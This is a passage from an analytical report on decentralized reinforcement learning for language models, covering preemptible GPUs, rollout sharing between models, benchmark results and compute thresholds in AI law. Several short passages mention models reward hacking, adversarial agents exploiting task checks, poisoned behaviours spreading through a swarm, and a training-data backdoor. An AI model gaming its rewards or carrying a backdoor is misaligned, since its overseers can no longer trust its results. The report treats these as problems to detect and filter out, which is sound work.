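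When a new worker joins, it downloads the current weights immediately instead of waiting for the next step. The trainer's own GPUs also generate rollouts at the start of each step, and they do so for longer when fewer preemptible machines are available. Every rollout comes from the latest weights, so there is no policy lag.

Wu and colleagues tested RLBoost by replaying records of when real preemptible machines became available and were reclaimed. The baseline used only the reserved machines, which alternated between generating rollouts and training on them.

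| Model | Increase in training speed | Increase in tokens per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 66% | 34% |
| 14 billion parameters | 97% | 49% |
| 32 billion parameters | 51% | 28% |

The savings come entirely from the discount on preemptible GPUs. Wu and colleagues assumed that an H100 costs about $10.47 an hour when reserved and $2.66 when preemptible. In a test with the 14-billion-parameter model, adding six preemptible machines made training about 2.25 times as fast and raised the hourly cost from $83.79 to $115.71, so the cost per token fell by 39%. If the added GPUs had cost as much as the reserved ones, the cost per token would have risen by 11%.

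Those reserved prices are also high. *AuroraRL* lists H100s from two smaller providers at an average of about $1.70 an hour with no long commitment, less than the preemptible price in RLBoost. An organizer who can rent at that price has little reason to put up with interruptions. Preemptible GPUs are more useful to organizations that already pay the large clouds' prices or have idle GPUs of their own.

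RLBoost's workers also had 50 Gb/s connections, about 85 times SHARDCAST's average speed, and came from a cloud provider that the organizer could trust. Its method of recovering partial rollouts would still help a volunteer network, where people switch off their computers without warning, but the organizer would then have to verify a single rollout generated by two untrusted workers.

Mixed hardware is a smaller problem. *AuroraRL* reports that generation speed varies two- to threefold between older L40 and A100 GPUs and newer H100s. The system gives each worker a batch suited to its speed and connection, and sets a deadline after which another worker can take over the task.

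### What agent tasks need besides a GPU

For math problems, the GPU does nearly all of a worker's job. A coding agent also needs a sandbox with the right files and programs, and CPUs to run its commands. At its peak, Reflection's sandbox fleet had about 103 virtual CPUs for each GPU configured to generate rollouts, though not all of those CPUs served training. RLBoost's preemptible machines had only 26 virtual CPUs per GPU, and a gaming computer with four graphics cards might have four to eight per GPU. A weaker GPU generates fewer rollouts at once, so it needs fewer CPUs, but its machine is still likely to run short of them when the commands are heavy, such as compiling a large program.

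Sandboxes also need storage and bandwidth. Lambert says large agent runs now use about a million environments. Many of them have their own software image, which the machine has to download. Reflection sends repeated attempts at a task to the same cluster so that they can reuse the image. A volunteer's machine that received tasks at random would rarely already have the image it needed.

The sandboxes must also isolate the agent's code from the rest of the machine. Reflection first used gVisor, a lightweight isolation system, but some of the more complex tasks didn't run correctly, so it moved those to small virtual machines. It also filters the agents' internet traffic to prevent reward hacking and harm to outside systems, but on a stranger's computer, the owner would control that filter.

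Hosting the sandboxes centrally would avoid these problems and prevent faked tool results. The sandboxes don't need to be next to the GPUs, since Reflection spread its own over more than 20 clusters in four regions. If each command took an extra tenth of a second, a rollout with 200 commands would take only 20 seconds longer.

Remote sandboxes don't reduce the memory that long conversations need. Reflection tested Beam on recorded coding sessions with 80,000 to 100,000 tokens of input per request. With INTELLECT-2's policy, a 100,000-token session would need 26 GB of cache, more than four RTX 3090s have left after loading the weights. The cache also takes up memory while the agent waits for a command to finish. The worker could delete it and reprocess the conversation later, but in Beam's training the cache supplied more than 94% of the input tokens, so without it the workers would have had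 to process over 16 times as much input.

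## Sharing experience between separately trained models

A rollout worker needs enough memory to run the shared policy and new weights after every step. Experience sharing removes both requirements by having each node train its own model on its own machine and send the other nodes only rollouts, as plain text. There is no central trainer, and each node can use any model it has the memory to train.

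Sharing rollouts takes very little traffic. *F-TIS* (Blagoev, Ersoy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that sends 8 bytes per token, including the token's probability. At that rate, 64 rollouts of 1,000 tokens take about 0.5 MB, compared with the 62 GB that each INTELLECT-2 worker downloaded per step.

Every node now trains a model, which takes about eight times as much memory as the weights alone. A 24 GB card that could generate rollouts for an 8-billion-parameter policy can fully train a model of only slightly more than 1 billion parameters.

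### How SAPO works

The main example is Swarm Sampling Policy Optimization (SAPO), which Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, developed at Gensyn. In each round, a node does the following:

1. It picks some questions with checkable answers and generates a group of rollouts for each.
2. It sends some or all of these groups to the other nodes, along with the questions, the correct answers and instructions for checking them.
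3. It discards the groups from other nodes in which every advantage is zero. This step is optional, since each node chooses its own filter.
4. It builds a training batch from its own groups and a random sample of the remaining outside ones.
5. It scores the batch with its own scoring program.
6. It updates its model with GRPO or a similar method, treating the outside rollouts as if its own model had written them.

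Nodes score rollouts themselves, so they don't have to trust reported rewards, but they still depend on the sender's answer key. They also can't use INTELLECT-2's probability checks, because honestly generated text from a different model may look improbable.

### The controlled test

Amico and colleagues trained eight copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 2,000 rounds on nine kinds of computer-generated puzzles, including arithmetic, logic and converting numbers between bases. Each node trained on eight groups of eight rollouts per round, and the researchers varied how many of those groups came from other nodes.

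| Own groups | Outside groups | Total reward | Compared with no sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 561.79 | |
| 6 | 2 | 854.43 | +52% |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093.31 | +95% |
| 2 | 6 | 945.87 | +68% |

With six outside groups, rewards also swung sharply during training. Amico and colleagues suggest this happened because the better models were learning from worse ones and the nodes were contributing too little to the pool. When each node generates only two groups, it has to draw its six outside groups from the 14 that the others produced, or fewer after filtering, whereas with an even split it draws four from 28.

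These runs differed in filtering as well as sharing. The sharing nodes could discard outside groups with no training signal, while the baseline trained on everything it generated. If one group in four is informative, a node working alone gets two useful groups out of eight per round. A node with an even split gets five, one of its own and four from outside.

Much of the 95% gain could therefore come from filtering, which a central trainer can also do. The experiment needed another baseline, in which a single node generated extra rollouts and kept the informative ones. However, the nodes with an even split generated only half as many rollouts as the existing baseline, which counts in favor of sharing.

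The baseline may also have been poorly tuned. The reported learning rate is Adam's default of 0.001, which is 1,000 times the rate in grail's tests with 7-billion-parameter models. The totals also sum rewards over the whole run, so they reflect how early the models learned as well as how good they became.

The answer format clearly did spread. The team first used an extra reward for correct formatting, but dropped it because the nodes picked up the format from one another almost at once. The poisoning experiments showed that unwanted behaviors can spread the same way.

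### The open test

Gensyn also ran SAPO on RL Swarm, its platform for volunteers, with thousands of nodes using various small models. After each round, a node could request a puzzle from a judge that Gensyn controlled, and the judge scored the model's single answer.

Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters did significantly better in the swarm than in isolation after about 175 rounds. Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters, which were stronger to begin with, did about equally well in both.

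The nodes in this test sampled outside rollouts at random, without discarding uninformative ones, so filtering can't explain Qwen2.5's gain. The gain is therefore better evidence for sharing itself than the result of the controlled test. However, the swarm included stronger models, and the weaker ones may simply have been learning from them. Amico and colleagues suspect that better sampling would help the stronger models too, but they haven't tested this.

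Gensyn's *CodeZero* later extended the platform to programming tasks. By May 2026, the *RL Swarm* project page listed no official swarms as running, although volunteers could still join community-run ones.

### Why a peer's rollouts can mislead

SAPO does not correct for the fact that outside rollouts were generated by a different model. In the F-TIS experiments, two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, shared rollouts without this correction while training on grade-school math. Both ended up significantly worse than when they trained alone.

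*Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen with a small example. A question has three possible answers, and the learner and its peer tend to make different mistakes. The table shows one version of the example. The last two columns give the direction and size of the push on the learner's score for each answer, before the model converts its scores into probabilities.

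| Answer | Learner's probability | Peer's probability | Push from learner's own rollouts | Push from peer's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33.3% | 2% | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Learner's usual mistake | 64.7% | 2% | −0.22 | +0.20 |
| Peer's usual mistake | 2% | 96% | −0.01 | −0.31 |

Nearly all the peer's rollouts contain a mistake that the learner hardly ever makes. Training against that mistake frees probability for the other two answers, and most of it goes to the learner's own usual mistake. The score for the correct answer rises too, but by less, so the learner becomes less likely to answer correctly.

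F-TIS therefore discards failed rollouts that are too unlike the learner's own output, while keeping successful ones. It also caps each token's importance ratio at 2. With both changes, the two models learned more slowly at first but eventually reached about the same performance as models trained alone. On a harder math test, the smaller model scored 47.0% instead of 40.6%, while the larger one scored 54.0% instead of 57.5%. Sharing usually helped the weaker model and hurt the stronger one in these experiments, though a 3-billion-parameter coding model gained 11 points from sharing with a smaller model.

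In principle, uncapped importance ratios would correct the mismatch exactly, but they introduce noise that Liu and colleagues show can grow with the average squared ratio. Even an average of 1.01 per token would compound to about 21,000 over a 1,000-token rollout.

### Retokenizing a peer's rollout

Different model families also split text into different tokens. One might divide "algorithm" into "al", "go" and "rithm", and another into "alg" and "orithm". A node can retokenize a peer's text with its own vocabulary, but the peer's probabilities are for tokens the node may not have, so it can't calculate importance ratios directly.

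Liu and colleagues solve this one word at a time. They add up the log-probabilities of the peer's tokens in each word, then divide the total evenly among the learner's tokens for that word. For example, if the peer splits a word into three tokens with log-probabilities of −0.2, −0.1 and −0.3, the total is −0.6. If the learner splits the same word into two tokens, each gets −0.3. In a test with texts of up to 8,192 tokens, the error was below 0.03%. Languages written without spaces need a version that works character by character.

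*Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) uses a simpler method that compares the two models' average log-probability per token over the whole rollout, so individual tokens don't have to match. This is reasonable for the models it checked, since Qwen's and Llama's token counts for the same reasoning differed by only 4%.

Retokenizing makes the probabilities comparable, but the models still assign different probabilities to the same text. When Liu and colleagues compared two Qwen models, 11% of rollouts had an overall probability ratio outside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. For a Qwen model and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, 70% did.

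### HACPO

Zhang and colleagues propose HACPO, a method that lets every model train on every rollout but adjusts for differences between the models, such as when the learner solves 30% of the current problems and its peer solves 60%.

- **Fairer baseline.** Averaging their rewards would give a baseline of 0.45, which is too high for the learner. HACPO halves the peer's rewards first, so the baseline is 0.3.
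- **More weight for stronger peers.** The learner doubles the advantages of the peer's rollouts, while the peer halves those of the learner's.
- **Less weight for unfamiliar text.** If the per-token ratio between the models is 0.9, a typical setting reduces the rollout's weight to 0.9², or 0.81.
- **Tighter limits within each step.** HACPO clips the ratio to between 0.8 and 1, and raises the lower limit after each update so that outside rollouts don't dominate the later ones.

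The experiments used 7,500 math problems. The next table gives average accuracy on seven math benchmarks. For models trained alone, it shows the best of three runs: GRPO, a related method called GSPO, and GSPO with twice as many rollouts.

| Model | Partner | Best result alone | Uncorrected sharing | HACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.7% | 58.3% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B | 79.9% | 69.1% | 81.8% |
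| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.7% | 42.5% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 57.9% | 52.6% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama 3.2 3B | 57.9% | 52.6% | 59.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.1% | 29.4% | 39.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 3.6 points over GSPO with double rollouts, which was often not the best way to train a model alone. The average gain over each model's best result from training alone is 2.7 points. The improvement is probably real, since it held up over five repeated runs with one of the pairs. Even the stronger partners gained, perhaps because they could still learn from weaker models on some problems. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had a higher success rate than its larger partner on 8.4% of the problems.

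However, HACPO's correction for unfamiliar text is very rough. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model read its partner's rollouts, the average ratio was about 0.90 per token. Over 700 tokens, that makes the learner more than 10³³ times less likely than its partner to write that exact text. The paper's mathematical guarantees cover the reward baseline, not this mismatch.

### Sharing rollouts, rewards or only successes

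Liu and colleagues compare three levels of sharing, using two Qwen models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters trained on the same math problems.

The first level pools all the rollouts. The smaller model finished at 69% with importance ratios and 58% without them. Even with the ratios, the two models' average accuracy was lower than when each trained alone.

At the second level, models share only their rewards. Each model trains on its own rollouts, but a peer's success raises the baseline against which its rewards are compared. Training this way was stable and sometimes worked slightly better than training alone. However, a model can't learn a solution it never finds itself, because it never sees its peers' text.

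The third level, success-gated transfer, shares a rollout only when all the learner's attempts at a problem fail and a peer's attempt succeeds. The learner then trains to imitate that one correct answer, alongside its normal GRPO update. Accuracy rose 17.9 points for the smaller model and 25.3 for the larger, compared with 16.9 and 21.5 when each trained alone. Each configuration had only one training run, so the smaller model's extra point could be due to chance.

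Transfers were rare. In a sample of 256 problems, one model needed borrowed answers on nine and the other on seven. Processing these answers increased the number of tokens by less than 1%, whereas pooling every rollout doubled it.

Success-gated transfer did much better with a Llama and a Ministral model, beating separate training by 10 to 30 points on several tests of science and common sense. But the scoring program marked correct answers wrong if they were in the wrong format. Models easily pick up formatting from each other, so some of this gain may come from learning the format rather than from better reasoning.

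*Learning Beyond What You Sample* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested HACPO and success-gated transfer on three other pairs of small models. Going by its published averages, HACPO scored about 1.9 points lower than plain GRPO, and success-gated transfer scored 0.6 points higher. The paper's own method, GRAFT, scored 2.1 points higher than GRPO. When all eight of the learner's attempts fail, GRAFT replaces them with a peer's whole group of attempts, including both successes and failures, and gives less weight to text to which the learner assigns low probability.

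The teams agree that uncorrected sharing hurts performance and that borrowing a peer's work on problems the learner can't solve gives a modest gain. Their rankings of methods are less reliable than these findings because each team's method wins in its own tests.

GRAFT kept most of its benefit, 1.8 points, when it used stored rollouts from peers that had already finished training. If this result holds more widely, models don't have to train at the same time to benefit from each other's rollouts, and a public archive of rollouts could replace much of the network.

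### Many modest models

When nodes in a swarm share experience, each node still trains its own model. More nodes give each model a wider choice of rollouts, but it still gets only the updates that its own machine can compute, and no model can be larger than one participant can train. In INTELLECT-2, by contrast, workers generated rollouts for a single model, so adding workers could speed up its training or provide more data.

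Gensyn's *RL Swarm* documentation suggests a starting model such as Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and participants can upload their updated weights at the end of a session. The experiments described here used models of at most 8 billion parameters. HACPO's tests used at most three models at a time, so they are weak evidence about a network of thousands.

Together, the models can solve more problems than any one of them. In a test by Liu and colleagues, two Qwen models each solved about 65% of 500 math problems, and 74% of the problems were solved by at least one of them. But a user would have to run both models and be able to tell which answer was right.

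HACPO is also meant for a quite different setting from a volunteer swarm. Zhang and colleagues have in mind an organization that needs several models, such as a small, fast one and a larger, more accurate one. The organization already pays to generate rollouts for each model, so reusing them across models is attractive. It also controls all the machines, so it doesn't have to worry about untrusted nodes.

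### Learning from a better model instead

Distillation is the obvious alternative for improving a small model. Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and then distilled it into the 1.7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model reached 46.0%, compared with 46.7% when trained alone and 49.3% with HACPO. HACPO also took about 14% less time to produce both models.

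In a similar test, Liu and colleagues trained two models separately and then fine-tuned each on the other's correct answers. Both finished 7 to 8 points below models trained only with reinforcement learning. For models of similar ability, sharing experience during training therefore seems better than fine-tuning on each other's answers afterward.

These tests provide little evidence about learning from a much stronger teacher, but HACPO's results include a more useful comparison. Qwen3-4B, which its developers had already distilled from stronger models, averaged 63.5% before any further training. The undistilled Qwen3-4B-Base reached only 60.1% with HACPO, and even an 8-billion-parameter base model reached only 63.0%. The distillation probably took far more computing than these short experiments, but anyone can download the distilled model.

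A SAPO swarm could include a strong teacher, since a node can contribute rollouts without training. The swarm would then be doing a form of distillation, and most of its benefit might come from that one node. A laptop owner training a small model can almost always find a stronger open-weight teacher. Learning from peers is most valuable when no better teacher exists, but models strong enough for that to be true are far too large for most volunteers to train.

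## What reinforcement learning adds to an open-weight model

INTELLECT-2 worked as a piece of engineering, but the model it produced was barely better than the one it started from. That model, QwQ-32B, was already a strong reasoning model that anyone could download. Jaghouar and colleagues compared the two on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
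| AIME24 | Competition math, 2024 | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME25 | Competition math, 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

AIME has 30 problems a year, so the largest gain equals two-thirds of one problem, and it nearly disappears on the 2025 problems. The difference in prompts could also have widened or narrowed the gap, since INTELLECT-2 was instructed to think for 10,000 tokens while QwQ-32B got its default prompt.

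The choice of starting model mattered much more than the decentralized training. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distillation of R1 is built on the same pretrained Qwen 2.5 model as QwQ-32B, but it scored 69.9 on AIME24 and 55.1 on LiveCodeBench. QwQ-32B was 6.7 and 11 points ahead of it before the decentralized training began.

Jaghouar and colleagues say that QwQ-32B had already been through so much reinforcement learning that large general improvements were hard to get. They suggest that a better base model, such as Qwen3, or better tasks would have brought larger gains. They attribute the drop on IFEval to training only on math and code.

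The runs were also short. The team did all its main experiments within two weeks, which at 22 minutes per step allows at most about 920 steps, or 3.8 million rollouts used for training. Rewards on the training problems rose significantly in that time, but little of the improvement carried over to the benchmarks. INTELLECT-2 is therefore weak evidence about what outside workers could achieve with a different base model, a longer run or harder problems.

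### grail's larger gains

Templar Research reported much bigger improvements with smaller models on the grail platform. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 7,000 math problems for 100 six-minute rounds, or about ten hours. Accuracy rose from 12.7% to 47.6% on the MATH benchmark and from 7.5% to 25% on AMC 2023, an American math competition. On grade-school math, it rose from 57.9% to 72.2%, but the first score was measured with four worked examples in the prompt and the second with none.

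These gains look less impressive beside the scores published by the model's developers. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists the same model, before grail's training, at 55.2% on MATH and 73.2% on grade-school math, both higher than grail's final scores. The two teams used different prompts and scoring programs, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the model could evidently do much of this math already.

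The results for 7-billion-parameter models have the same problem. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports gains of 50.1 percentage points on MATH and 49.4 on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, with little variation across three runs of each. A gain of 50.1 points requires a starting score below 50%, yet the Qwen team reports 75.5% on MATH for the same model. The math reward covered formatting as well as correctness, so much of the gain probably came from the model learning to format its answers so that the scoring program could read them.

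grail is better evidence that decentralization doesn't make the training worse. Templar Research ran a conventional version of the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment, with similar settings but fresh rollouts at every update. The two learning curves stayed close together, and grail's final scores matched or slightly exceeded those of the conventional run. Templar Research cautions that it compared only one run of each, although five internal runs of its own system ended at nearly the same level.

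### Results from central clusters

Prime Intellect, the company with the most experience of decentralized reinforcement learning, got its best results with INTELLECT-3, which it trained centrally. According to the *INTELLECT-3 Technical Report*, the model achieved state-of-the-art results for its size in math, code, science and reasoning. The model's size is one plausible reason Prime Intellect didn't use volunteers.

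Reinforcement learning can produce large gains when the starting model has had little of it. DeepSeek gained 62 points on AIME 2024 by starting from a model that had only been pretrained. INTELLECT-2 gained 2.2 points on the same test because earlier reinforcement learning had already given its starting model most of the easy improvement.

Beam, which Reflection trained from scratch, improved on long tasks late in a large reinforcement learning run. At a high reasoning-effort setting, its score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, rose from 35% when the run was 79% complete to 41% at the end. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, reinforcement learning also let the model reach a given score with fewer tokens and make better use of a larger token budget.

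But a huge run doesn't guarantee a leading model. Marshall notes that Beam trails the best Chinese open models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that Beam scored 18 on the index of the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, placing it 11th of the 12 open-weight models listed. Anyone planning a decentralized run has to compare its expected gain with the gain from downloading a stronger model, which takes no training.

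### New abilities or better reliability?

A policy can learn only from rollouts that it or another model has generated, so if every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. This raises the question of whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often.

Researchers test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

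$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Training has raised its average success on a single attempt from 16% to 45% but reduced the range of problems it can solve. With 100 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve the first and have an 87% chance of solving the second, while the trained model would solve only the first.

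In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one or a few attempts at a problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made models better at finding solutions the base models could already produce.

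High values of *k* can exaggerate a base model's ability. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Some of the base models' successes at high *k* may therefore come from luck rather than reasoning.

NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) challenged the conclusion by training for longer and on more kinds of task. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained for over 2,000 steps on problems that included math, code and logic puzzles. It beat its base model across a wide range of *k*, with the largest gains where the base model had been weakest, and it solved some tasks on which the base model failed every time.

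These findings are compatible, because a model can learn parts of a solution separately. Suppose a puzzle requires two skills, and the model applies each correctly 1% of the time. It will solve the puzzle about once in 10,000 attempts, too rarely to learn from it directly. If training on easier puzzles raises each skill to 50%, the success rate on the hard one rises to 25%. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, but sampling the old model more often could not have produced the same result in practice.

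Templar Research's run doesn't settle the question. On its training problems, success on a single attempt rose from about 3% to 41%, and success within five attempts rose from 10% to 63%. The trained model did far better with one attempt than the original did with five, but five attempts are much too few to show what the original could do with hundreds.

Beam offers some newer evidence, although Reflection didn't run this test either. Beam's score on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts online, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 while it trained on no search or browsing tasks, so something it learned from math, science and programming evidently transferred. Microsoft AI (2026) says that the earlier stages of training for its own model, MAI-Thinking-1, supply broad knowledge but don't specify how to solve long tasks or how much to reason about each one.

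Beam's final answers also became more predictable during training, but its reasoning didn't. Reflection's figures convert to a geometric mean token probability that rose from about 78% to 94% in the final answers and fell from about 53% to 50% in the reasoning. If training only concentrated probability on a few familiar solutions, the reasoning should have become more predictable too. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the mix of tasks changed five times during the run.

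For long tasks, the distinction between gaining new abilities and using existing ones more reliably matters less. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time finishes the whole task about 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it 82% of the time. To a user, that gain in reliability would look like a new ability. The case that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities is strongest for short runs on math, the kind that outside workers have mostly supplied.

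### How gains grow with computing

Reinforcement learning tends to improve a model slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Researchers from Meta and several universities fitted this pattern with an S-shaped curve. If *C* is the computing used so far and *R*₀ the starting reward, the expected reward is

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*A* is the ceiling that the reward approaches, *C*_mid is the compute needed to get halfway there, and *B* controls how steeply the reward rises.

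For illustration, take a starting reward of 0.20, a ceiling of 0.60, a halfway point of 1,000 GPU-hours and *B* = 1:

| GPU-hours | Expected reward | Gain from the last fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | |
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 16,000 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| 64,000 | 0.59 | 0.02 |

Adding rollout workers moves a run further along this curve but doesn't raise the curve. A network that reached 16,000 GPU-hours in this example would gain almost nothing from recruiting three times as many volunteers again. INTELLECT-2 may have been in a similar position, since QwQ-32B had probably already achieved much of the available improvement on ordinary math problems.

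The ceiling applies to one model, one training method and one set of problems, so it isn't a permanent limit on what the model can learn. The fitted reward comes from held-out problems like those in training. A larger model has a higher ceiling, and a better method can also raise it. In the same research, running the model's final layer in FP32 raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other choices mainly affect how quickly the reward rises.

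Reflection reports "no sign of a plateau" in Beam's results as it added compute. The run may still have been on the steep part of its curve. But Reflection also kept changing the tasks, which changed the curve, and it introduced harder software problems when the run was 83% complete. The last two published checkpoints fall on either side of that change, so more compute alone may not explain the improvement on DeepSWE between them.

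### How many gaming cards would match Beam's run?

Lambert estimates Beam's reinforcement learning at about 7.1 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA GB300s. To finish that in 30 days, an organizer would need about 9,900 of these GPUs running continuously.

The number of consumer cards needed to replace GB300s depends on whether memory capacity, memory bandwidth or compute limits the work. A GB300 has 288 GB of memory, reads about 8,000 GB a second and performs about 2,500 trillion BF16 operations a second. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB, reads about 1,800 GB a second and performs about 210 trillion operations a second. The table assumes that both GPUs use the same fraction of their capacity and that no work is lost to slow connections, audits or late rollouts.

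| Resource to match | RTX 5090s per GB300 | Cards needed, running all day | Cards needed, eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 4.5 | 44,000 | 132,000 |
| Memory capacity | 9 | 89,000 | 266,000 |
| BF16 arithmetic | 12 | 118,000 | 353,000 |

The fairest way to compare cards is by memory bandwidth for generating rollouts and by arithmetic speed for training on them. If volunteers generated rollouts but did no training, they would need about a fifth fewer cards. Epoch AI counted just over 800 community workers in INTELLECT-2, some of which had several GPUs.

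The main obstacle is that RTX 5090s couldn't run Beam. It would take 32 of them just to hold the weights in BF16, with almost no memory left over, and splitting each copy across that many homes would make generation far too slow. The table therefore describes a network with Beam's total capacity, but one that generates rollouts from many copies of a much smaller model. Cost is a smaller obstacle. At the 35 cents an hour that Song and colleagues paid for an RTX 5090, the all-day figures for bandwidth and arithmetic come to between $11 million and $30 million for the month, if that price held for an order that large.

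The gap was much smaller at the start of 2025. DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning took 140,000 H800 GPU-hours. On the same assumptions, between 360 and 920 RTX 5090s could supply that much capacity in a month, and INTELLECT-2 assembled a network of about that size. Volunteers had roughly matched the amount of computing in R1's run, though not the size of its model. By late 2026, matching Beam's run would have taken about 120 times as much computing.

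### Good tasks are scarce

Adding workers produces more attempts, but training also needs suitable problems. Reflection collected several million tasks for Beam and kept nearly one million. It wanted tasks that the model solved only some of the time, with rewards that were never wrong.

Public collections of tasks were useful early on, but they needed heavy filtering for a model as strong as Beam. None of the public command-line tasks Reflection investigated met its standard. Tasks from commercial vendors were good but expensive, so the company built its own systems for generating tasks.

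Reflection's software tasks show why this is hard. An agent takes a past change to a code repository, rebuilds the environment as it was before the change, and writes tests that must fail on the old code and pass on the new. Several AI judges then look for subtler faults. One checks whether the tests reject reasonable solutions that the instructions allow, and another tries to write a wrong or incomplete solution that passes.

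The command-line tasks went through similar checks. A reference solution had to earn full reward in all five trials, and a program that did nothing had to earn zero in all five. An adversarial agent then tried to earn the reward without doing the work, and Reflection discarded every task on which the agent succeeded.

Even math problems with known answers need filtering and editing. Reflection removed questions whose answers were easy to guess, because a policy rewarded for guessing may stop working through problems. Reflection also rewrote questions to specify units and precision, so that a correct answer of 3.51 meters per second wouldn't be marked wrong when the stored answer was 3.5.

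During Beam's training run, a judge reviewed software and command-line solutions that had passed their tests, and gave no credit to those that had exploited a flaw. Reflection updated the judge's instructions during the run as the policy learned new exploits. A loosely organized network would need someone to maintain the judge, and everyone else would have to trust that person's decisions.

INTELLECT-2 had enough tasks, but their quality was a problem. Two weeks of training at 256 problems per step would have used at most about 235,000 groups of rollouts, fewer than one for each of its 285,000 tasks. Many of the tasks may have been too easy for the policy, because the team had selected them with a much weaker model.

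Outside computers can help with part of this by running the many trial rollouts needed to measure a task's difficulty and search for exploits. Writing good tasks requires people with specialist knowledge. Jaghouar and colleagues think a community is well placed to do this because contributors can build environments independently. INTELLECT-3 drew on one such collection, Prime Intellect's Environments Hub. But accepting tasks from strangers carries a risk. The backdoor described in *Backdoors in RLVR* entered through the training data, so no check on rollout workers would have caught it.

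### Where outside workers can still produce gains

The easiest gains come from a base model that has had little reinforcement learning, but they are often the least valuable because developers usually release a post-trained version alongside the base, as Alibaba did with Qwen3. A volunteer run that raises the base model's score on a math test from 20% to 60% has no practical benefit if the post-trained version already scores 70%.

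A better target is a skill that the original developer neglected and that a program can check with little computation, such as writing in an uncommon programming language or using a specialized scientific library. The model would have room to improve, and no existing model with that skill would be available to download. A volunteer network has enough memory and computing power to train models of up to about 30 billion parameters this way. None of the published runs with outside workers has tried it, so this suggestion is based on how the method works rather than on results.

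Training on a narrow skill can weaken others, as INTELLECT-2's lower IFEval score suggests, but it doesn't always. Beam's software-engineering scores held steady when Reflection trained it only on math, science and competitive programming for about a quarter of its run. However, Reflection tracked a broad set of benchmarks throughout and could change the mix of tasks, and a small project would also need to do both.

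Volunteers mostly can't run long agent tasks on the strongest open-weight models. But a company that didn't pretrain such a model can train it further on clusters it trusts, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5.

A more convincing test of volunteer training would start from a model with room to improve, measure it first with the best available prompt, and run the same training on a central cluster for comparison. INTELLECT-2's starting model lacked that room, and grail's starting scores were too low to be a fair baseline. The evidence so far supports the claim that outside workers can train a model about as well as a central cluster can, at least at small scale. It doesn't show that they have produced a model much better than one people could already download.

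## Whether training-compute thresholds catch this kind of training

Some AI laws place extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computing to train. A volunteer training run that starts from an open-weight model may add less than 1% to the computing used to train that model, so whether such a law applies depends on whether it counts the original developer's computing as well as the volunteers'.

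Lawmakers use training-compute thresholds, rather than tests of every model, to pick out the few that might be dangerous. Training compute is convenient because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, which a developer can estimate before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe it as an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but the most suitable one at present.

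The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. They mainly require developers to publish information about their models and report safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

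### How the EU counts

The EU AI Act has two compute tests for a group that improves someone else's model. The model's total compute determines whether the Act presumes systemic risk, and the amount of compute the group added determines whether the group takes on a provider's duties.

The total includes the base model's training, because the guidelines count the compute used to produce any weights a developer starts from. It also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, even data the developer throws away. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

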